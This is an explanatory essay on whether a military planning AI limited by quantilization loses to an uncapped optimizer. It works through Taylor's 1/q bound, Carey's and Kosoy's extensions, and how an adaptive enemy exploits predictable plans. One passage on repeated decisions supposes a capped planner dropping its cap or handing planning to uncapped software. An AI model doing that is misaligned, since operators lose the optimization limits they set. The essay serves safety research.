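# Whether a mildly optimizing military AI loses to a fully optimizing adversary

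## The question and the two kinds of planner

A military planning AI drafts plans for a campaign or battle and ranks them for a commander. Some AI safety researchers have proposed that powerful planners, military or not, should search less hard for the top-ranked plan and stay closer to what people would ordinarily choose, because the top-ranked plan may do harm that nobody told the software to avoid. In war, a side that restrains its planner this way may lose to an enemy whose planner is unrestrained.

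### What a planning AI ranks, and what its score leaves out

Armed forces call a candidate plan a course of action. Staff officers analyse the mission, draft several courses of action, wargame each one against an expected enemy, and recommend one to the commander. In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) describe how software could do all four steps. Two of the three work for South Korea's defence ministry and its defence research agency.

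Their system is a design on paper, but working tools already do part of the job. War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff* reports that at Nellis Air Force Base in 2025, an AI system built courses of action in under a minute with 97 percent viability, while human planners took roughly 19 minutes and reached 48 percent. The trial lasted two weeks, and the vendor had cleaned and translated the data beforehand. "Viable" meant only that a plan could work within limits such as fuel and force composition, which is easier than beating an enemy. Machines can also search far more widely than a staff can. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that in an earlier experiment in the same series, two vendors' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem.

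To rank plans, the software needs a *utility function*, a formula that turns a plan's outcome into a number, higher for outcomes the designers want more. Since nobody knows the outcome in advance, the software ranks plans by expected utility, the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *IFPV*, give an unusually explicit example. Their system, built on large language models, looks for the plan with the highest "global utility", working from estimates of mission success, losses and time. It then runs the candidates through a combat simulator many times and ranks them by a Plan Quality Score:

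score = λ₁ × (mission success rate) − λ₂ × (losses and ammunition used) − λ₃ × (deviation from the planned routes)

The λs are weights that the designers choose, and the success rate is the share of runs in which the plan destroys the enemy's core target. The formula has no term for escalation, an ally leaving the coalition, or civilian deaths, so changing the weights would not account for them. The simulator holds bombers, fighters, air-defence units and a target on a two-dimensional map, and does not model allies.

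Harm of this kind is an *unspecified cost*, meaning one that the operators care about but left out of the utility function. They forget some of it. They leave out much of it knowingly, because including it would mean predicting how a foreign government will react and weighing that reaction against the loss of a bomber on a single scale. Park and colleagues restrict their design to tactics and operations and exclude strategy, because strategy also involves diplomacy and politics. Their system records hospitals and cultural heritage sites when it maps the battlefield, but the criteria they name for choosing a plan are its probability of success, estimated damage and reliability. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Human machine teaming in battle management*, the planners in the Nellis experiment weighed risk, fuel, time, the mix of forces and routing. That list also omits allies and escalation,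 unless "risk" is meant very broadly.

A commander can still reject a bad plan. Agent Network, a US system that scans intelligence and gives commanders options within seconds, does not itself select or strike targets, according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. That safeguard is imperfect. War on the Rocks warns that fluent machine output can hide a weak assumption from an officer who did not build the plan, and cites research by Lauren Kahn, Emelia Probasco and Ronnie Kinoshita on how little protection a "human in the loop" offers when the interface nudges users to defer. The kind of plan the software ranks first therefore matters.

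### Maximizers and quantilizers

A *maximizer* always takes the option with the highest expected utility. Leaving a drawback out of the objectives is more dangerous with a maximizer than with a human planner who works from the same written objectives, because a hard search tends to find plans that reduce the drawbacks the formula counts by increasing those it omits. Suppose one bomber route crosses a neutral country, but is shorter, avoids the enemy's air defences, and scores best on success, losses and ammunition. A staff officer would probably reject it even without a rule against it, but a maximizer whose formula omits neutrality would always choose it.

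Jessica Taylor proposed an alternative while she was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI. Her paper on *quantilizers*, for a 2016 workshop, starts from the same worry. In the announcement, MIRI's *New paper*, the illustration is a maximizer whose task is to win money on the stock market and which has no regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction of a set of ordinary actions, and it works in three steps:

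1. Start from a *base distribution*, which gives the probability with which people would choose each action. For a military planner these are the probabilities with which human staff would choose each plan, and the plans come from doctrine, the body of approved methods that officers learn.
2. Rank the actions by expected utility and go down the list from the top until the base probabilities add up to a chosen fraction, *q*.
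3. Pick one action from that top group at random, in proportion to the base probabilities.

If people choose action *a* with probability p(a), the quantilizer chooses it with probability p(a)/q if it lies in the top group and with probability zero if it lies outside. An action that straddles the boundary gets the remaining probability. A smaller q means stronger optimization, and at q = 1 the machine only imitates people.

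The design is related to *satisficing*, an older idea in which an agent accepts anything that passes a threshold. A satisficer can pass its threshold in some bizarre way, or by building a maximizer to do the work. A quantilizer is unlikely to do either if people would very rarely do so, because its probability of taking an action is based on theirs.

Ryan Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) explains why human habits might be worth trusting even though people also make terrible plans. Whoever writes down the objectives may forget some possible failures, but should remember the mistakes they often make themselves. The failures missing from the formula should therefore be ones that people seldom commit, so a random draw from human-like plans will seldom hit them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes the point with a large heap of apples, one of them rotten. A random pick is very likely fine,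 whereas a hard search by a faulty standard might end up choosing only among bad apples. The same work questions where a trusted base distribution would come from. It also points out that performance seems to improve as the operator adjusts q, while the risk grows until the system fails, possibly without warning.

Doctrine is the natural source of a base distribution for a military planner. Park and colleagues already propose to train their wargaming models on doctrinal principles, historical combat data and the courses of action that officers judged best in tactical discussions. Nobody in this literature has fielded a quantilizer for war. The entry *Quantilization* on LessWrong, the forum where much of the discussion took place, describes the design as more a theoretical tool than something engineers could build today.

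For example, human staff might have 100 doctrinal plans for an operation and be equally likely to choose any of them, so each plan has a base probability of 1 percent. A planner that is a quantilizer with q = 0.1 ranks the 100 plans, keeps the ten best, and picks one of those at random, so each of the ten has a 10 percent chance.

| Who chooses | Best-ranked plan | Each plan ranked 2 to 10 | Each plan ranked 11 to 100 |
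|---|---|---|---|
| Human staff (q = 1) | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Quantilizer (q = 0.1) | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Maximizer over the same 100 plans | 100% | 0% | 0% |

If the route over the neutral country is the top-ranked plan, human staff choose it once in a hundred operations, the quantilizer once in ten, and the maximizer always. Taylor proved in general that a quantilizer's expected unspecified cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, a limit called the 1/q bound.

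The limit on optimization, or *cap*, consists of the number q and the list of plans. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer in the example would take the best doctrinal plan every time, as the maximizer in the table does, but it would still be capped because it could never choose a plan that human staff would never choose. A true maximizer is not limited to the list. It may take plan 101, which no officer ever thought of, and a program that generates hundreds of candidates per problem has many chances to find such a plan. The plan could be brilliant, or it could be the neutral-airspace route in a form that nobody recognizes.

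### Two meanings of "fully optimizing"

An uncapped military planner could be either of two quite different machines.

One kind of planner predicts what the enemy will do, treats that prediction as fixed, and chooses the plan that does best against it. Park and colleagues describe such a system, which works out the most likely enemy course of action, wargames its own plans against it, and selects the plan with the highest likelihood of success. They acknowledge that the plan can fail if the prediction is wrong.

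The other plays a *minimax strategy*, the strategy with the best result against an opponent who plays a *best response* to it. A best response is the strategy that does best against a given strategy of the other side. For example, an attacker can come by the north road or the south road, and a defender has a single reserve that stops any attack on the road where it stands.

- If the attacker always comes north, the defender's best response is to put the reserve in the north, and every attack fails.
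- If the attacker tosses a fair coin, the reserve stops half the attacks wherever it stands, and the defender can do no better.

The coin toss is the attacker's minimax strategy. If a forecast gives a 70 percent probability that the reserve is in the south, a planner that maximizes against the forecast sends every attack north. As long as the forecast holds, its expected success rate is 70 percent, compared with 50 percent for the coin toss. Once the defender works out how the planner chooses, the defender moves the reserve north and the planner's success rate drops to zero, while the coin toss would still succeed 50 percent of the time. Game theorists call this gap of 50 percentage points the strategy's *exploitability*, meaning how much it loses, compared with the minimax strategy, when the opponent plays its best response.

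Huang and colleagues' system falls between the two. They test each plan against a simulated opponent that moves its defences and fire during the battle according to where it predicts the attackers will go, while the attackers must follow their plan exactly. This test is much harsher than a fixed forecast, and the score depends heavily on the choice of opponent. In the easier of two settings, plans written by the language model Qwen3-Max-Thinking succeeded in 67 percent of runs when another language model, GLM-5, controlled the defence, and in 4 percent when the specially trained opponent did. (The GLM-5 results are all exact thirds, so there may have been only a handful of runs.) Even the harsher test is not minimax, because the trained opponent takes the action its model rates most probable, which is not necessarily the one that hurts the plan most. The "robust" success rate that Huang and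 colleagues report, 60 percent for their own planner, is the lower of its averages on the two difficulty settings, not its success rate against the worst possible enemy response.

A quantilizer also picks at random, like the coin-tossing attacker, but its odds come from human habit and the ranking. They don't account for how the enemy could respond, so all ten of the top plans may use the north road.

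### The argument that the capped side loses

In September 2015, Taylor ended a technical note on quantilizers with a list of problems for future research, the last of which was whether one could use something like a quantilizer to "win". She had in mind an organization with access to superintelligent AI that wants to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe, for example by shutting down rogue AI projects, and would rather use a conservative agent than a maximizer. She wrote that it would help to know what capabilities such a situation demands, and so whether a conservative agent could supply them. A state at war faces a similar question when its target is an enemy headquarters rather than a rogue AI project.

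Official policy in the United States leans towards a pessimistic answer. The Department of War (2026), in the Secretary's January memorandum on AI strategy, describes military AI as a race and tells commanders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means the match between what an AI system pursues and what its operators want. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* reports that a later strategy, which covers warships and Marine Corps units, repeats the trade-off. Both documents concern the pace of adoption and do not address how hard a planner should optimize, but anyone who accepts their reasoning about speed can easily extend it to a cap on optimization.

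Spelled out, the case against capping a military planner has four premises.

1. **The cap costs strength.** A planner that draws from the top tenth of doctrinal plans will, on average, field a weaker plan than one that may take the best plan it can find.
2. **Lost strength means defeat.** Between sides with otherwise equal means, the one with weaker plans loses the war, and does not merely win more slowly or at a higher price.
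3. **The safety bought does not survive an adaptive opponent.** An *adaptive opponent* changes its behaviour in response to how the other side chooses plans. It can arrange matters so that ordinary, doctrinal plans lead to the very harms that the cap should make rare.
4. **Nobody can hold rivals to the same cap.** Each side gains by dropping the limit while the other keeps it, and neither can see inside the other's planner.

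The conclusion is that a state that caps how hard its planner optimizes loses to one that does not, gets no lasting safety in return, and cannot avoid this by agreement.

Each premise supports a different part of the argument. If the cap weakens plans only slightly, or if wars depend mostly on things other than the quality of plans, a capped side can still compete. If the cap keeps a planner safe even against a clever enemy, a government might reasonably accept a somewhat higher chance of defeat in exchange for a lower chance of catastrophe. And if rivals could hold one another to such caps, capped planners would mostly face other capped planners. The kind of opponent also matters. Any maximizer might produce stronger plans than a quantilizer, but only an opponent that studies how the quantilizer chooses can exploit its habits. A planner that works from a fixed forecast of the enemy's plan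 does not do that.

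## What quantilization guarantees, for one decision and for many

The argument's third premise is that the safety a cap provides will not survive an adaptive opponent. To judge it, we need to know what a quantilizer guarantees when nobody is adapting. For a single decision, the guarantee is a short theorem with a simple proof. For a campaign of many decisions, the guarantee may weaken very quickly or not at all, depending on how the costs of the decisions combine.

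### The 1/q bound and its proof

The probability that human staff choose plan *a* is p(a), and the probability that the quantilizer chooses it is Q(a). The cut-off is the lowest expected utility for which the values of p(a) for plans scoring strictly above it sum to at most q. As before, Q(a) is p(a)/q above the cut-off and zero below it, and plans exactly at the cut-off share the remaining probability.

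Definitions of quantilization differ slightly on ties. The definition in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) divides the remaining probability among tied plans in proportion to their base probabilities, while Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, lets the designer put them in any order. Suppose staff are equally likely to choose any of 100 plans, q = 0.1, and eight plans score above the cut-off while three tie on it. Each of the eight gets 10 percent. Under proportional sharing, the three tied plans split the remaining 20 percent equally, about 6.7 percent each.

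No plan a is chosen with probability greater than p(a)/q. This only needs checking for plans tied at the cut-off. The tied plans and those above them have a combined base probability of at least q, since otherwise the cut-off would be lower, so the remaining probability gives each tied plan at most p(a)/q.

The bound follows in one step. Let c(a) be the unspecified cost of plan *a*, which is zero or positive. Multiply both sides of Q(a) ≤ p(a)/q by c(a) and add up over all plans:

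Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ p(a) × c(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected unspecified cost, and the right side is 1/q times the staff's. The proof assumes nothing about the cost except that it is never negative, so the operators don't need to know which plans do harm, or even what kind of harm to look for.

As MIRI summarizes Taylor's result, the expected cost is at most 10 times the staff's for q = 0.1 and at most 100 times for q = 0.01. Whether the cost gets that high depends on which plans do the harm. In each of these cases the staff's average cost is 1 and q is 0.1:

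- All 100 plans cost 1. The quantilizer's average cost is also 1.
- Twenty plans cost 5 each, and they include the ten best-ranked. The quantilizer's average cost is 5.
- One plan costs 100 and ranks among the top ten. The quantilizer's average cost is 10, the most the bound allows.

The bound is a multiple of the rate at which officers' own plans cause harm, so it offers little protection when that rate is high. If officers' plans drive an ally out of the coalition in 2 percent of operations, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does so in at most 20 percent. If the officers' rate is 10 percent, the bound is 100 percent, which is no protection.

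### Why no other rule does better under the same bound

A planner could satisfy the bound by imitating staff too, but Taylor also proved that the quantilizer has the highest expected utility of all the rules that obey the bound for every possible cost.

The proof starts by showing that any such rule must keep every plan's probability at or below p(a)/q. Suppose a rule chooses some plan more often than that, and that this plan is the only harmful one, with a harm of 1/p(a). The staff's expected harm is then 1, while the rule's is above 1/q, which breaks the bound. If the staff would never choose the plan but the rule might, the plan's harm could be arbitrarily large without raising the staff's average, so no bound would hold. This is why the cap has to exclude plan 101, which no officer thought of.

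Each plan's probability therefore has a ceiling, and the probabilities must add up to 100 percent. The planner gets the highest expected utility by doing what a quantilizer does, which is to raise the best plan to its ceiling, then the next best, until no probability remains. Any other distribution gives probability to a worse plan while a better one is still below its ceiling, so shifting probability to the better plan would raise expected utility.

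The same calculation is used in finance, where conditional value at risk, a standard measure of risk, is the average loss in the fraction α of cases where losses are highest. As *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) explains, it also equals the highest expected loss that can be produced by changing the probabilities, if no outcome may become more than 1/α times as likely. With utilities in place of losses and q in place of α, this is the quantilizer's expected utility.

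Other ways of adding randomness do not give the same protection. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which one action leads to a state with an accurately reported reward slightly below the maximum. Many other actions lead to a state where a faulty signal shows the maximum although the true reward is zero. Two common randomized methods, one that favours actions with higher apparent value and one that takes the apparent best action but occasionally acts at random, spend nearly all their time in the faulty state. A quantilizer that picks among states with high apparent reward, instead of among actions, goes to each state half the time.

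Mixing imitation into the objective can fail too. Carey considers algorithms that maximize a weighted sum of the score and closeness to human behaviour. Such an algorithm may take the same action every time. If people would take that action in one case in a million, the algorithm takes it a million times as often, and its expected unspecified cost can be a million times theirs.

### An imagined adversary with a budget

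Taylor also interpreted the theorem as a case where an adversary chooses the unspecified costs. The planner's score is an estimate of a true utility that also counts those costs. The operators don't know how wrong the estimate is for any one plan. They assume only that the unspecified cost averages at most *k* over the plans staff would choose. The adversary knows the planner's probabilities and spreads costs over the plans as harmfully as it can without pushing that average above *k*.

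Putting one unit of cost on a plan uses up p(a) of the adversary's budget and lowers the planner's expected result by the probability with which the planner chooses that plan. The adversary therefore does most damage by spending everything on the plan whose probability has risen most compared with the staff's. Against a quantilizer this costs at most k/q, so the planner's guaranteed result is:

(average score of the plans it picks from) − k/q

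Some quantilizer always has the best guarantee of this kind, but the best q depends on k. Suppose the 100 equally likely plans score 1, 2, 3, up to 100 points. The table gives the result each rule guarantees.

| Staff's average unspecified cost (k) | Best doctrinal plan only (q = 0.01) | q = 0.1 | Imitation (q = 1) | Best choice of q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 85.5 | 49.5 | 86.4, at q = 0.14 |
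| 10 | −900 | −4.5 | 40.5 | 55.8, at q = 0.45 |
| 50 | −4,900 | −404.5 | 0.5 | 0.5, at q = 1 |

Setting q = 0.1 is nearly ideal when k = 1, but when k = 10 the guaranteed result is negative, and imitating staff would be safer. Taylor's version also lets the planner do nothing, which counts as zero. The planner should do nothing if even the best quantilizer cannot guarantee a positive result, which in this example happens once k exceeds 50.5.

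So no value of q is safe in itself. *Embedded Agency* asks how anyone would estimate the expected error or choose an acceptable level of risk. This is harder for a military planner, because its k would have to be estimated from the harm caused by past staff plans. The worst harms, such as a war that spreads to another country, are so rare that past plans provide little evidence about them.

Everitt and colleagues express the assumption as a count, supposing that only a few states of the world give a false reward. Their agent explores every state, then picks one at random from those that look good enough and stays there. If at most 0.1 percent of states are false, and good states are plentiful, it loses at most about 6 percent of the maximum reward per step compared with an agent that knows the true rewards. Under the same conditions, agents that used Bayesian reasoning to infer the true rewards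 could lose nearly everything. Choosing at random helps because errors often lie in the states a maximizer would choose. Everitt and colleagues point out that it would achieve nothing if the false states were scattered at random.

The imagined adversary sees how the planner chooses and can make the planner's top-ranked plan the harmful one, so the guarantee already covers the worst distribution of harm across plans that the budget allows. That budget depends on what would have happened if staff had chosen the plan, and a real enemy doesn't have to stay within it.

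### When ordinary plans have hidden benefits

Human habits can also do good that the formula leaves out. For example, officers may warn an ally before a strike out of custom, and the warning may keep the alliance together. Carey therefore splits a plan's value into an explicit reward, which the designers wrote down, and an implicit reward, which they did not and which may be positive or negative. He calls human demonstrations *k-adequate* if their average implicit reward is at least −k. If the implicit reward is never positive, this is the same budget as before.

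Now suppose that no plan has a hidden benefit greater than *c*. For each plan, measure how far its implicit reward falls short of c. The shortfall is never negative, and for staff it averages at most k + c, so the 1/q bound applies and the quantilizer's average shortfall is at most (k + c)/q. Its guaranteed result is then:

(average score of the plans it picks from) + c − (k + c)/q

This is Carey's theorem with the terms rearranged. Even a modest c allows a large loss. Suppose 99 of the 100 plans have a hidden benefit of 10, so c is 10, and one has a hidden cost of 990. Staff break even on average, so k is zero. If the harmful plan ranks in the top ten, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 loses 90 points on average, because it picks that plan ten times as often as staff do and has dropped 90 of the plans whose benefits offset its cost. As c grows, the guaranteed result falls without limit, and if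 hidden benefits are unbounded there is no guarantee.

Carey works out which rule has the best guarantee under different limits on the implicit reward.

| What the operators can assume | Rule with the best guarantee | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden benefits are at most c; hidden harm may be of any size | Quantilizer | average score + c − (k + c)/q |
| Hidden harm is at most c; hidden benefits may be of any size | Maximizer or imitation, depending on the numbers | highest score − c, or staff's average score − k |
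| Neither has a limit | Imitation | staff's average score − k |

If harm is limited but benefit is not, every plan that a quantilizer keeps could do the maximum harm, while the offsetting benefits belong to plans it has discarded. It then does as much harm as a maximizer and scores lower. If neither is limited, any departure from human habit is dangerous. A plan that the machine picks more often than staff do could cause enormous harm, while a plan it picks less often brings enough benefit to leave the staff's average unchanged. The machine's expected result can then be arbitrarily bad.

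For a military planner, the harm could be as large as a nuclear war, so a limit on harm offers little reassurance. A limit on hidden benefits is plausible for choices such as a supply route, but much less plausible for choices that may start or prevent a war, since the benefit of preventing a disaster is as large as the harm it would do. Suppose half of all doctrinal plans include a pause in which the enemy can back down, and the pause lowers a plan's score because it takes time. The top ten plans may then all lack it. According to MIRI's summary, Taylor identified a related weakness, which is that quantilizers do poorly where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

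### Many decisions in a row

In a campaign, the planner chooses repeatedly. Taylor showed with a small example that applying a quantilizer to each choice is quite different from applying it once to the whole series. The player plays two games, and in each names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that much utility. The base distribution makes all numbers equally likely. Here q is 12.5 percent, or one eighth.

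If the player quantilizes each game separately, both numbers always fall between 0.875 and 1. Under the base distribution, this happens on average only once in 64 tries. If all the harm comes from such pairs, the expected harm is 64 times as high as under the base distribution.

If the player quantilizes the two games together, it ranks pairs of numbers by their sum and picks from the best eighth, the pairs that add up to at least 1.5. The dangerous pairs are in this group but make up only an eighth of it, so the expected cost rises by a factor of 8. The player's average total utility is about 1.67, less than the 1.875 from separate quantilization but more than the 1 from the base distribution.

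A planner that quantilizes *n* decisions separately can make a particular sequence of choices up to (1/q)ⁿ times as likely as staff would. With q = 0.1 and ten decisions, that is a factor of ten billion. Suppose staff in a crisis have a 10 percent chance of holding an exercise near the border, a 10 percent chance of calling up reserves, and a 10 percent chance of jamming a satellite, all independent. They do all three in one crisis in a thousand, and the combination looks like preparation for an attack. If each measure ranks first in its own decision, three separate quantilizers with q = 0.1 take all three every time. A single quantilizer with q = 0.1 that ranks whole combinations takes all three in at most one crisis in a hundred.

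A planner can also keep the overall factor at 10 by rationing how hard it optimizes. Over ten decisions, it could use q = 0.79 each time, which is close to imitation, or use q = 0.1 once and imitate for the other nine. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015) contains the matching result for risk. In a process with many stages, the conditional value at risk of the cumulative loss equals the highest expected cumulative loss that an adversary could cause by changing the probabilities at each stage. The product of the adversary's changes along the way must stay within a single limit, so it cannot make the worst change at every stage.

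Quantilizing whole campaigns means picking at random among high-scoring plans, which gives little protection if those plans all score well because of the same error. Everitt and colleagues describe a world with one falsely rewarding state that an agent can enter and leave by many routes. Policies, meaning complete rules for what to do in each situation, can then look different while all getting their high scores from that state. Similarly, a military simulator that overrates one kind of deception could inflate the scores of hundreds of campaign plans. The 1/q bound would still hold, but staff-like plans that often use the deception would already have a high average cost. Everitt and colleagues therefore require that the policies in the draw get their rewards from different states.

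Quantilizing each decision separately is much safer if the harms simply add up, with no extra harm from combinations of decisions. The harm from each decision then grows by a factor of at most 1/q, and so does the total, however many decisions there are.

Taylor warned against taking this for granted. She imagined a trading program that buys or sells one share every minute, where the base distribution makes either choice equally likely. Another computer records each trade as a 0 or a 1 and, after a million trades, runs the record as a program. If the trades spelled out the code of a dangerous AI, anyone who assumed additive costs would still calculate that the trader was at most twice as costly as random trading, because no single trade had become more than twice as likely. Taylor added that quantilizing each trade separately would not actually produce such a sequence, but the additive assumption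 alone does not rule it out. She left open whether some condition between the two would permit ordinary repeated decisions and exclude cases like this.

Repetition also gives a planner more chances to remove its cap. According to *Embedded Agency*, a quantilizing agent has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds other agents. If officers would hand planning to uncapped software in one decision in a thousand, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 might do so in one in a hundred. Over 100 independent decisions, the chance of at least one handover would be about 10 percent for the officers and could reach 63 percent for the quantilizer.

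### Kosoy's version for a changing situation

Taylor's two games are independent, but in a campaign each decision changes the situation the planner faces next. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, extended quantilization to this case using a *Markov decision process*, which consists of states, actions, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action. A state might describe where the forces are and how much fuel they have. Each state gives a known reward, and Kosoy adds an unknown penalty that also depends only on the state. Rewards and penalties add up over time, and later ones may count for less.

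Human staff follow a *reference policy*, which takes the place of the base distribution. As in Taylor's second reading, an adversary distributes penalties over the states, subject to a limit k on the average penalty that the reference policy would incur. What matters now is how much time each policy spends in each state. If staff would have troops massed at the border 1 percent of the time and the planner would have them there 8 percent of the time, the ratio for that state is 8. The planner's guaranteed result is:

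(its average reward) − k × (the highest such ratio over all states)

Kosoy calls a policy *quantilal* if it maximizes this number. Such a policy is generally not a random draw from a top fraction of anything, because the transition rule constrains how much time the planner can spend in each state.

The formula has no exponent that grows with the number of decisions, because it adds the penalties together. It can still account for harmful combinations of actions if the states record enough history, but this requires many more states. In the crisis example, one state could stand for "exercise held, reserves called up, satellite jammed". Staff would reach it in one crisis out of a thousand, while a planner that always took all three measures would reach it every time, so the ratio would be 1,000 and the guarantee would be very poor.

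Kosoy also proved that quantilal policies can in principle be computed in time polynomial in the size of the problem, so the task is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization. There is always a best quantilal policy that depends only on the current state and the time, or on the state alone if later rewards are discounted at a constant rate. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, it may need to choose at random.

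All of this assumes the transition rule is fixed and known. In a war, the rule has to include the enemy's reactions, since they help determine the next state. The same action in the same state must lead to the same probabilities for the next state, whether the planner or the staff chose it.

### What the guarantee assumes

For a military planner, the guarantee depends on four assumptions.

1. **The operators know what ordinary plans cost and how often staff choose them.** If the true k is five times the estimate, so is the possible loss. Errors in the base distribution matter just as much. If a model of doctrine gives a 1 percent probability to a plan that officers would choose once in 10,000 operations, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 may choose it 1,000 times as often as they would.
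2. **Hidden benefits have a limit.** Without one, only pure imitation keeps a guarantee.
3. **Costs add up across decisions, or the planner quantilizes the decisions jointly.** Otherwise the factor may be as high as (1/q)ⁿ.
4. **The cost of a plan does not depend on who chooses it, or how.** An overflight must provoke the same reaction whether an officer or a quantilizer picked the route, and an enemy who studies the planner can make sure that it doesn't.

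## What happens to the guarantee when the opponent adapts

An enemy that learns a machine now does the planning can prepare for the plans it is likely to choose. The 1/q bound still holds, but the number multiplied by 1/q may be much larger than the one the operators measured.

### Cost as a function of both sides' choices

So far the unspecified cost c(a) has depended only on the plan *a*. In war it also depends on the enemy, so we write it as c(a, b), where *b* is the enemy's policy. The policy covers what the enemy prepares in advance and how it reacts to what it sees. For example, the enemy might keep air-defence batteries inland and move them to the coast if bombers appear there. When the outcome depends partly on chance, c(a, b) is the average cost.

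For any fixed b, each plan again has a single cost that is never negative, so the proof of the bound works as before:

Σ Q(a) × c(a, b) ≤ (1/q) × Σ p(a) × c(a, b)

The guarantee holds even if the enemy reacts to the plan it observes. The cost of every coastal plan already includes the effects of moving the batteries, whether an officer or a quantilizer chose the plan.

The estimate of the sum on the right fails, because operators get it from past operations, when the enemy was responding to human staff. If b₀ is the enemy's policy in those operations and b₁ is its policy towards the machine, operators can estimate Σ p(a) × c(a, b₀), but the bound requires Σ p(a) × c(a, b₁). That is the average cost staff would have incurred if they had kept choosing plans in their usual way while the enemy prepared for a machine, and no past operation provides that figure. Kosoy's version of quantilization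 has the same weakness, because its transition rule changes when the enemy switches from b₀ to b₁.

A similar difficulty arises in machine learning when an opponent can change the rewards. *Reinforcement Learning under Threats* (Gallego, Naveiro and Rios Insua, 2018) extends the Markov decision process so that the reward and the next state depend on the opponent's action as well as the agent's. In one test, the agent chooses between two identical boxes. The opponent keeps a running estimate of which box the agent prefers and puts the reward in the other. A standard learning program, which treats the reward as a fixed property of each box, does badly, while a program that also models the opponent learns to do as well as possible.

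The programs in that test at least receive feedback on the rewards they miss. A planner gets no such feedback about a harm that its formula omits, so its ranking stays the same however much the enemy increases that harm. Officers would probably abandon a route that had repeatedly got them into trouble, but a quantilizer would do so only after someone had updated its base distribution.

### What an enemy can do to the 100-plan example

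Suppose human staff were equally likely to choose any of the 100 doctrinal plans, so the enemy spread its preparations evenly over them, and each plan led to 1 unit of harm that the AI's objective didn't count. The staff's choices would average 1 unit of harm, and so would those of a quantilizer with q = 0.1 facing the same preparations.

Now the enemy finds out which ten plans the quantilizer draws from and moves all its preparations to them. Each of the ten now does 10 units of harm, and the other 90 do none. Staff would still average 1, but the quantilizer averages 10, the most the bound allows. With an opponent that didn't adapt, this would happen only if the highest-ranked plans were the harmful ones by bad luck, but an adaptive opponent makes them harmful deliberately, so the worst case becomes the one to expect.

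The enemy may also adopt a measure that it never used before. Suppose a measure would do 50 units of harm to any of the ten plans and none to the rest, and the enemy would lose 20 units by using it. Staff choose one of the ten plans in only one operation out of ten, so the measure would do them an average of 5 units of harm, and the enemy had no reason to use it. Against the quantilizer, it does 50 units every time. The bound still holds, because 50 is ten times the average of 5 that staff would suffer if they faced the same measure. But the operators used the historical average of 1, and the quantilizer's harm is 50 times that.

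More generally, if a measure puts a cost of *d* on the ten plans, the adversary had no reason to buy it against staff at a price above *d*/10, but should buy it against the quantilizer at any price below *d*. Past operations show no measures priced between those two figures. The theorem does not limit *d*.

The result can be worse than imitation. If the plans score from 1 to 100 points, as in the earlier example, the ten best average 95.5, and operators who believe that k = 1 expect at least 85.5 after unspecified costs, but they get 45.5. Imitating staff would have given them 49.5, because the enemy would not have bought the measure. A higher q would have done better than either. At q = 0.3, the ten plans come up in a third of operations, so the measure would do about 17 units of harm for a price of 20, and the enemy would again not buy it. If the enemy had no other new measure available,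 the planner would be sure of about 82 points. However, the operators must know what the enemy's options cost it to find such a value of q.

Picking a plan at random hides which one comes next, but an enemy can still learn the list of plans by watching. After 20 operations, an observer would on average have seen about nine of the ten. An enemy with a copy of the doctrine and a good guess at the scoring formula might work out the list before the first operation.

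A predictable maximizer is an even easier target. If it chooses from the same 100 plans, the enemy can put a cost of 100 on only the best-ranked plan, which the maximizer always chooses. Staff would use that plan once in 100 operations, so their average cost would still be 1.

| Unspecified costs after the enemy prepares | Staff's average | Quantilizer's average (q = 0.1) | Maximizer's cost (same 100 plans) |
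|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on every plan | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 on each of the ten best-ranked plans, 0 elsewhere | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 50 on each of the ten best-ranked plans, 0 elsewhere | 5 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 on the best-ranked plan, 0 elsewhere | 1 | 10 | 100 |

The maximizer does no better than the quantilizer in any of these cases, so the enemy's adaptation is no reason to replace a quantilizer with a maximizer of this kind. A quantilizer is harder to compare with a maximizer that invents its own plans. No bound covers plan 101, so there is no limit to the harm the enemy can make it cause. But the enemy has to predict plan 101 to prepare for it, whereas it may be able to read the doctrinal plans in a manual. A planner that plays a minimax strategy would vary its plans to make them harder to predict, but only to protect what its formula counts.

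### Costs the enemy wants, ignores or shares

The figures above assume that the enemy wants the operators' unspecified costs to be high. That is true of some costs only.

Civilian deaths are the clearest example. An enemy that hopes to discredit an attacker gains from each civilian the attacker kills. It can place command posts in apartment blocks near the targets that the ten likely plans would strike, then show foreign journalists the results. It has the same motive as the imaginary adversary in Taylor's theorem, but no fixed budget. For harms of this kind, operators should assume that the historical average is too low by an unknown amount.

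The enemy is indifferent to other costs, such as damage to a neutral country's fishing grounds. It moves its forces for military reasons, and the cost rises or falls as a side effect. The operators' estimate goes out of date, but the enemy isn't trying to raise the cost. The cost will probably still rise somewhat, because the enemy will concentrate its defences where the planner concentrates its attacks, and heavier fighting does more incidental damage. If the cost rises from 1 to 2 on the ten likely plans and stays at 1 on the others, staff would average 1.1 and the quantilizer would average 2, which is well within the 10 that the operators had allowed for.

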